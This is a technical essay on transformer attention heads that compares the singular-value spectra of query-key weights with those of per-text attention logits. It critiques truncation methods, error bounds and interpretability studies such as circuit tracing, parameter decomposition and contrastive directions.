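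Sanyal and colleagues also calibrated a RoBERTa model on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on NewsQA. Truncating layers 8 to 11 lowered its F1 from 57.95 to 56.25, while truncating layers 4 to 7 lowered it to 25.87. So in the late layers, the directions chosen on Wikipedia passages were also adequate for news articles. Both datasets consist of English questions with answers in a passage, so the test doesn't cover other languages or a switch from prose to code.

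The MiniLM result looks too stable, because every layer group gave the same F1 whether the calibration set had 1, 16, 64 or 256 examples. One text should give somewhat different variances from 256 texts, which should change at least a few borderline choices. The identical scores could mean that the calibration data did not affect the selection in that test.

### Truncation under RoPE

With RoPE, the query-key matrix depends on the distance between tokens, and $M$ is the matrix for distance zero. Sanyal and colleagues decompose $M$ for Llama-2-7B and treat the result as an approximation. They argue that their bound on the truncation error is the same at every distance because rotation preserves lengths.

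This argument depends on the shortened queries and keys staying in the head's original coordinates. The formula for the new weights instead uses the singular directions as coordinates, so RoPE would rotate different pairs of dimensions together. This would change the scores even if the head kept all 128 directions. In a two-dimensional head, for example, doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate leaves the score at distance zero unchanged. After a quarter turn, the doubled query coordinate is multiplied by the second key coordinate, which was not halved, so the rescaling changes the score. Meng and colleagues consider their pruning method infeasible with standard RoPE for this reason.

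The small rise in Llama's perplexity, from 5.47 to 5.58, is therefore surprising. Either the code kept the original coordinates, or layers 8 to 11 don't depend much on exact scores. Truncating those layers had a larger effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Overlap with its reference answers fell from 0.536 to 0.495.

### Lee's bound on the attention error

Lee truncated the logits of each text instead of the weights. Let $p_i$ be the attention weights of query $i$, and $p_i^{(r)}$ the weights that result from keeping only the $r$ strongest components of the row-centred logits. Lee proved that

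$$\|p_i - p_i^{(r)}\|_1 \le \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{L}} \sum_{k>r} \sigma_k.$$

The left side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. The $\sigma_k$ on the right are the singular values of the dropped components. The number $\beta$ bounds how strongly the patterns concentrate on single tokens, since no squared entry of any singular vector may exceed $\beta/\sqrt{L}$.

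The proof first shows that dropping component $k$ changes any one logit by at most $\sigma_k$ times the largest entries of the component's two singular vectors, which is at most $\sigma_k\beta/\sqrt{L}$. Adding these bounds over all dropped components limits the error in any logit. Lee then shows that the L1 distance between two softmax outputs never exceeds the largest difference between their logits.

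Two sets of attention weights can differ by at most 2, which happens when they fall on entirely different tokens, so the bound is informative only if it is below 2. Lee used texts of 256 tokens and found median values of $\beta$ from 2.5 to 5.6. Even with $\beta = 2.5$, the bound is below 2 only if the dropped singular values sum to less than 12.8.

Lee doesn't report that sum, but the LLaMA-3.2-1B head plotted in the companion paper allows a rough estimate. The first token's logits average about 6.1 above the row mean, so this column adds at least $256 \times 6.1^2$, or about 9,500, to the summed squares. In the median head of this model, 20 components leave out about 2% of the summed squares, which would be at least 190 here. Singular values whose squares sum to 190 must sum to at least $\sqrt{190}$, or 13.8, so the bound is at least 2.15.

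This estimate ignores the other logits and puts the remainder into one component, so the true figure is much higher. If the other logits had a standard deviation of 1 and the remainder were spread over the 44 remaining components, the bound would be about 40. The inequality is correct, but it gives no useful bound at rank 20 for a head like this one.

Taking the median of $\beta$ is also generous, because the proof requires a value that covers every singular vector in the head. Lee found values as high as 14. At 256 tokens, a $\beta$ of 14 means that one token accounts for 14/16, or 88%, of a singular vector's squared length.

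Lee writes that the bound shrinks as texts get longer, because of the factor $1/\sqrt{L}$. But the singular values of the logits grow roughly in proportion to $L$, so the bound grows with $\sqrt{L}$ if $\beta$ stays the same. If the patterns spread evenly over the additional tokens, $\beta$ would fall as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and the bound would stay about constant.

### The measured attention errors

Lee's direct measurements are more useful than the bound. Half the L1 distance is the share of attention that moves from one token to another. The ranges below cover the medians for the five models.

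| Components kept | Share of squared logits kept | L1 distance, average row | Attention moved, average row | Attention moved, worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90–98% | 0.31–0.46 | 15.5–23% | 45–65.5% |
| 20 | 96–99% | 0.18–0.29 | 9–14.5% | 26–42% |
| 40 | 99–100% | 0.05–0.14 | 2.5–7% | 8–19.5% |

Ten components keep 90% to 93% of the sum of squares in four of the five models, and 98% in GPT-2. But roughly 15% to 23% of the attention goes to the wrong tokens, and about half or more does in the worst row. Lee says these measurements confirm the bound's prediction, but a bound above 2 would be consistent with any result.

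Lee's formula also applies the softmax to whole rows, including later tokens that the causal mask would hide, so the errors in the attention the models use could be larger or smaller.

The effect of the misplaced attention depends on the value vectors. If a head moves 20% of its attention from one token to another with the same value vector, its output doesn't change. Li and Yao make a related point about the combined output of several heads, whose spectrum also depends on their values and output weights. Lee did not measure the change in the heads' outputs or in perplexity, and left open whether errors in successive layers add up or cancel.

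### Can a fixed projection use the low rank?

Lee argues that fixed projections cannot exploit the low rank of the logits. Yet Sanyal and colleagues removed more than half of the directions in four RoBERTa layers, choosing the same directions for every text, with almost no loss in performance. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of projection and very different numbers of directions.

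Lee's argument starts from the flat spectrum of $M$, so it applies to projections that come from the weights alone. The flat spectrum is not an obstacle to fixed projections whose directions are chosen using data. SVD-Attention and the method of Wong and colleagues both choose their directions on a calibration set, and *KQ-SVD* (Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2025) does the same for stored keys.

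Keeping 29 of 64 directions is also a much easier target than keeping only the 2 to 11 components that account for 90% of the sum of squared logits. A set of 29 can include directions that only some texts use. Lee's claim could therefore hold for a projection onto ten directions but fail for one onto 29.

SVD-Attention kept fewer directions in one model, DistilBERT. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, a head keeps at most 7 of 64 directions, because the seven highest scores always make up at least 7/64 of the total, or 11%. When Sanyal and colleagues used this setting in the first two layers, accuracy on a five-way sentiment task fell only from 49.95% to 45.73%. This is weak evidence against Lee, because the task hardly needs attention scores. Accuracy was still 38.2% when they raised $\epsilon$ to 1 in all six layers, which removes essentially every direction.

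A model that tolerates truncation in a few layers may not tolerate it in all of them. ViT-B lost about 3 points of accuracy with three layers truncated at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and 33 points with all twelve. Even in a layer that tolerates truncation, a head might lose directions that it uses on real text. The loss might have no visible effect on the task, because later layers can make up for the error or ignore that head's output.

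Ten directions may be too few even for a method that adapts to each text, like Abdali and colleagues' method. Lee's truncation uses the ten components that minimize squared error for each text, and it still misplaces about a fifth of the attention. No fixed set of ten directions can have a smaller squared error.

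## What the spectra say about how a head behaves

Lee's claim that the compression comes from the data is about how many components a head's scores need. Singular values show how many strong directions a matrix has, but not what those directions detect. High-rank weights and low-rank logits therefore don't show that the input determines what the head does, or that we can learn little about this from its parameters.

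### A fixed rule and changing cases

$M$ gives a score to every possible pair of input vectors, including pairs that no text has ever produced. (With RoPE, there is one such scoring rule for each distance between tokens.) Training fixes the rule, and the text determines which pairs the head applies it to. If most texts produce the same few kinds of pairs, most of the rule doesn't matter for most texts, even though it still covers every pair.

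Whether the weights or the inputs explain a head's behaviour depends on the comparison. A head's weights are the same for every text, so if it attends differently in two texts, the inputs explain the difference. All heads in a layer receive the same input vectors, so if two of them attend differently in the same text, the difference comes from their weights. For example, slash heads attend by distance and hardly respond to content. They receive the same vectors as the other heads in their layer, yet most heads in the same models don't show this pattern.

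In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the joint role of weights and text in terms of singular directions. A head can pass information between two tokens only if one has a component along a query-side direction of $M$, the other has a component along the matching key-side direction, and the singular value is not negligible. They also tested how selective this transfer is in Llama 3.2-1B by putting two words side by side and measuring how much the first changed the effect of the second on the model's answers. Animate nouns such as "student" changed the effect of "who" more than that of "which". The test replaces a word's whole hidden state, so it can't show which directions carried the information.

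### Equal spectra, opposite behaviour

Reversing the sign of $M$ reverses the sign of every logit. If a query's logits are 2, 1 and 0, its attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With $-M$, the logits are −2, −1 and 0, and the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. But $M$ and $-M$ have the same singular values, since the minus sign only flips the key-side directions. A head with $M$ and a head with $-M$ therefore have the same weight spectrum and, on every text, the same logit spectrum, even though they rank the tokens in opposite order.

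Singular values also don't reveal whether attention is mutual. Consider these two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have two singular values equal to 1. If one token has the vector (1, 0) and another (0, 1), the first matrix gives them a score of 1 in both directions. The second gives 1 when the first token is the query and −1 when the second is. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) weakens the strongest singular components of $M$ to reduce false statements by vision-language models. Like Jamil and Kapadia, it also splits $M$ into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts, to test whether the unwanted tendencies come from mutual or directional attention.

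A flat spectrum makes individual singular directions harder to interpret. When two singular values are equal, the SVD can return any rotation of the two directions, as long as the query and key sides rotate together. When they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions a lot. The subspace the head reads from remains well defined, but the individual directions within it may not be meaningful.

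### Comparing heads without running text

Some analyses of the weights don't depend on singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* measures how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace a later head reads from. The measure is the overlap $D$ used earlier for key subspaces, multiplied by the number of dimensions. It treats all 64 directions of a GPT-2 head alike, so it works even when the spectrum is flat. The paper argues that analyzing weights can show properties that hold for the whole model, whereas findings from particular prompts depend on those prompts.

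The paper compares the projection kernel with an older composition score, which gives more weight to directions with large singular values. In a two-layer model, previous-token heads feed later induction heads, which help the model continue a repeated sequence. The projection kernel was high only for the two pairs linking the main induction head to the two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for just one of those pairs and gave relatively larger values to many unrelated pairs.

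In GPT-2 small, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlation was only −0.25 to 0.19. Part of that drop is a selection effect, since a pair can enter the group by scoring high on just one measure. But the choice of measure still affects which pairs score highest. In the two-layer model, the directions were more informative without their singular values.

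### When attention localises

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, tried to predict a head's behaviour from a spectrum. They call a spectrum concentrated when all its eigenvalues are close to a single nonzero value, so a concentrated spectrum is flat rather than dominated by a few directions.

Their theory assumes that the input vectors form a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a Gaussian step with covariance $\Sigma$. It also assumes a symmetric $M$, and replaces the softmax with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. A token counts as contributing to learning if its value falls between the cutoffs, because only there does a small change in its score have any effect. When the last token of a long text of $T$ tokens is the query, the value for token $i$ before the cutoffs has approximately

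$$\text{mean} = \left(\frac{i}{T} - \frac{1}{2}\right)\frac{\text{tr}(W)}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{variance} = \left(\frac{2i^2}{T^2} + \frac{7}{12}\right)\frac{\text{tr}(W^2)}{\lambda^2}, \qquad W = M\Sigma.$$

Here $\text{tr}(W)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $W$, $\text{tr}(W^2)$ is the sum of their squares, and $\lambda$ is the constant that scales the scores. Attention localises, in their sense, when the first sum is far from zero and the second is small. The ratio of the first sum to the square root of the second captures the shape of the spectrum:

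| Eigenvalues of $W$ | Sum | Sum of squares | Ratio | Predicted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 equal to 1 | 64 | 64 | 8 | Can localise |
| 32 equal to 1, 32 equal to −1 | 0 | 64 | 0 | Roughly uniform |
| One equal to 8, 63 equal to 0 | 8 | 64 | 1 | Roughly uniform |

If $\Sigma$ is the identity, $W$ equals $M$, and the singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The first two rows then have identical weight spectra, with 64 singular values of 1, but the theory makes opposite predictions for them. We therefore can't tell from Lee's singular values whether the theory predicts localised attention in a real head.

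The theory also involves the input data, as well as the weights. The eigenvalues of $W$ are those of $\Sigma^{1/2} M \Sigma^{1/2}$, the same kind of product that determines the logit spectrum. Bao and colleagues used $M$ in place of $W$ in their experiments, after simulations with uneven $\Sigma$ gave a similar trend.

"Localised" also has an unusual meaning. In one limiting case, with $\text{tr}(W)/\lambda = 5$, the tokens that count lie between 50% and 70% of the way through the text. Later tokens get the most attention but no longer count, because they have reached the upper cutoff. Bao and colleagues trained a single-layer, single-head model with 128 dimensions on Wikipedia text, penalising large entries in $M$ and, with varying strength, any departure of the eigenvalue sum from 1. Strengthening the second penalty generally gave a smaller spectrum, lower perplexity and more evenly spread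 attention. This is good evidence that the spectrum affects training, but not that a flat spectrum makes a head pick out a few tokens. They also acknowledge that real text doesn't fit the random-walk model well, and that they can't explain why localisation improves performance.

The random walk is still useful for testing inferences from spectra to behaviour. Suppose $M$ is the identity and the steps are equally large in each of very many directions. The dot product of the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ is then roughly proportional to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $i$ and $j$. On a long text, one component accounts for about 96% of the summed squares of the row-centred logits. The vectors drift in different directions in each text, so the main key-side direction changes from text to text.

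This head produces almost the same table of scores on every text, even though it has perfectly flat weights, low-rank logits and directions that depend on the text, so those three properties together don't show that the text controls a head. Among the visible tokens, the most recent ones get the highest scores. Replacing $M$ with $-M$ would give the highest scores to the oldest tokens instead.

### Splitting the weights into parts with separate effects

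Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, called subcomponents. Unlike the components of an SVD, these need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. The method trains the subcomponents so that the model needs as few as possible at any one token. It enforces this by removing those it has marked as unnecessary, in random and in deliberately harmful combinations, and penalising any change in the model's predictions.

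Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 per token, or between eight and nine per matrix. It therefore uses many subcomponents across all texts but few on any one token, which resembles the gap between the weight and logit spectra. The per-token count doesn't measure rank, however, because different tokens in a text can use different subcomponents.

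If the query weights contain the product $a_c b_c^T$ and the key weights contain $a'_{c'} b_{c'}'^T$, this pair contributes

$$(x_i \cdot b_c)\,(a_c^T R^{\,j-i} a'_{c'})\,(b'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

to the unscaled score of query $i$ and key $j$. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens, so an analyst can compute it without running any text. The outer factors show how strongly the two tokens activate the pair. The formula thus separates the rule from the cases to which a text applies it.

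In the model's second layer, query subcomponent 316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. Their middle factor is largest at short distances in several heads, which suggests that together they produce attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had it. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Query subcomponent 316 also interacts with key subcomponent 119, which matters on only 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The weights always contain both interactions, but the second operates only when the text contains these boundary tokens.

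The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the necessary subcomponents raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training computation. Removing certain combinations of subcomponents marked as unnecessary also ruins the predictions, though it took a long search to find those combinations. The method divides up parameters, but it uses text to determine which parts belong together, so it doesn't show that weights can be understood without data.

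*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 on the indirect object identification test. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". One late head makes the correct name less likely. Three query components that respond to prepositions and verbs, together with a key component that responds to names, contribute most to its attention score from "to" to "Mary". Removing them shifted the head's attention. According to the paper, some of the mechanisms are too broad because they don't distinguish one name from another.

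### The directions that one prompt uses

Finding which part of $M$ matters for a particular prompt requires the prompt's vectors. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why a head attends from one token to another. The method separates a token's vector into contributions from the embedding and from each earlier head and feed-forward layer. It then splits each contribution along the singular directions of $M$, so each piece has one source and one direction. It estimates how much each piece adds to the attention weight after the softmax, then removes pieces, starting with those that add the most, until the weight falls below a threshold.

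In the main test, the threshold was 2.5 times uniform attention, or about 0.17 for a query that can attend to 15 tokens. The removed pieces show which earlier parts of the model caused the head to attend there, and through which directions. Repeating the procedure on those parts gives a circuit, a map of the connections behind one prediction.

On indirect object identification, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, it had 215, compared with 7,086. In every combination of model and task, the most common number of singular directions per connection was one. Removing the traced signals changed the model's performance on the task more than removing random ones, although the edited vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

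The prompts came in two forms, with the correct name either first or second in the opening pair. Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on the surface wording than GPT-2's, which fell into two groups that matched the name order. The two groups shared many components, including a head in the tenth layer that copies the correct name to the end. But the signals reaching this head's query side had a negative cosine similarity between typical circuits of the two groups. The head relied on a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair" when the correct name came second, and on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first.

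This head has the same weights and performs the same task in both cases, but the directions it uses depend on the prompt. They vary with the form of the sentence, not just the individual names. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits also grouped first by name order and then by language. These results fit the earlier evidence that texts of one kind share directions that other kinds use less.

The short lists of singular directions don't show that a head uses only one direction at a time, since several connections can reach it through different directions. The tracing procedure also tends to produce short lists because it stops as soon as attention drops below the threshold. A useful control would repeat the tracing after randomly rotating the singular directions within the head's subspace. If the lists became much longer, the singular directions would have a special role even in GPT-2, where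 the weight spectrum is nearly flat.

The labels may also be unreliable, because language models both wrote and judged them. Judged this way, the descriptions fitted the signals' strongest examples better than random examples for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

Franco and colleagues apply RoPE's rotation to the input vectors, which leaves each head with a single $M$. Position then counts as part of the input, as it does in GPT-2.

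### Finding directions by contrast

An analyst who already has a feature in mind can search for its directions without decomposing $M$. In their work on contrastive covariances, Lee and colleagues collect queries $q$ with two sets of keys. The keys $k_+$ match the query on the feature, and the keys $k_-$ don't, while everything else stays as similar as possible. They then compute the difference

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[q k_+^T] - \mathbb{E}[q k_-^T]$$

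and take its SVD. The main singular vectors give the directions that represent the feature in queries and in keys, and the number of components needed for 99% of the summed squares gives its rank. In small trained heads with known features, the method found the correct ranks as long as the features fitted into the head's dimensions. When they didn't, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

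The main experiments used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one, prompts listed items from several categories and then named one category, and the chosen heads attended to its members. In Llama, $\Delta$ had rank 1 for each of five categories. This is less informative than it looks, because all queries for "fruits" have the same target. If the queries vary independently of the keys, $\Delta$ is the average query times the difference between the two average keys, so its rank can't exceed 1.

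The causal check is stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues took one token from the requested category and one from another, and swapped the parts of their keys in the five-dimensional category subspace. Much of the attention moved with the swapped parts, while swapping five random dimensions had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use features outside the subspace.

In another experiment, prompts placed nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. A head can find the answer by order, matching the third object to the third box, or by the object's identity. For Llama, Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts to build one contrast for order and one for identity in nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. The order feature usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity feature rank 9 or 10. Swapping either feature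 between two keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

The order directions also worked for objects that Lee and colleagues had not asked about when computing $\Delta$, so the directions are not specific to a single prompt. If the two features don't overlap, they take up 11 to 13 of the head's 128 dimensions. That is close to the 10 or 11 components that Lee needed for logits in heads of the same size, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Lee counted components of all scores on passages from books, whereas these counts cover two chosen features in one artificial task and leave part of the logits unexplained.

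### Reading the two spectra together

Comparing the two spectra is still a good way to decide what to test next. A spectrum should count as steep if it is steeper than the spectrum from random weights or inputs of the same size, and as flat if it is similar to that spectrum.

| Weights | Logits | Explanations that remain | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Steep | The weights are enough by themselves, and the inputs may be too | Random weights on the recorded inputs |
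| Flat | Steep | Concentrated inputs, inputs that share few directions with the weights, or a bonus that all queries give to certain keys | Random weights on the recorded inputs, and double centring |
| Steep | Flat | Inputs that vary little along the strong directions, or position effects that add components | Input variance along the strongest directions of $M$, and logits without rotation |
| Flat | Flat | Even inputs, or uneven inputs whose strong query directions meet weak key directions | Size of the inputs along the query-side and key-side directions of $M$ |

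When both spectra are steep, a high effective rank after replacing the learned weights with random ones would mean that the inputs alone don't explain the low rank. The strongest direction of $M$ may not produce the strongest pattern in the logits. In RoBERTa, choosing which directions to keep by singular value alone did far more damage than choosing them by taking the inputs into account as well. An analyst should therefore check whether removing the top direction changes the head's attention before interpreting that direction.

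Lee's models mostly have flat weight spectra and steep logit spectra, though Mistral-7B's weight spectra are noticeably steeper than those of random weights. If random weights also give steep logit spectra, the inputs are enough to cause the low rank. If they don't, the cause is the match between inputs and weights, and the trained directions are worth examining even though the weight spectrum is flat. A low rank that disappears after double centring comes from certain keys scoring higher across queries, as with an attention sink. Comparing the directions across texts then shows whether the cause is the particular text or something common to all of them.

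If the spectrum of $M$ is steep but the logit spectrum is flat, the strongest directions of $M$ may have little effect on attention. The inputs may have only small components along those directions, or every key may have the same component, which only adds a constant to each row of logits, which softmax ignores. If leaving out the position rotation makes the logit spectrum steep, the rotation was adding the extra components.

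The weights and logits can both have flat spectra even when the inputs are strongly uneven. Suppose the inputs are three times as large along one coordinate as along another, and $M$ pairs each coordinate with the other. Both logit components then have strength 3 × 1, so the logit spectrum is flat. A flat logit spectrum can also come from a head in which every token attends only to itself, or from one that matches dozens of features. Running both heads on random tokens would distinguish them, because tokens in the first would still attend only to themselves, while the second would lose most of the features it matches.
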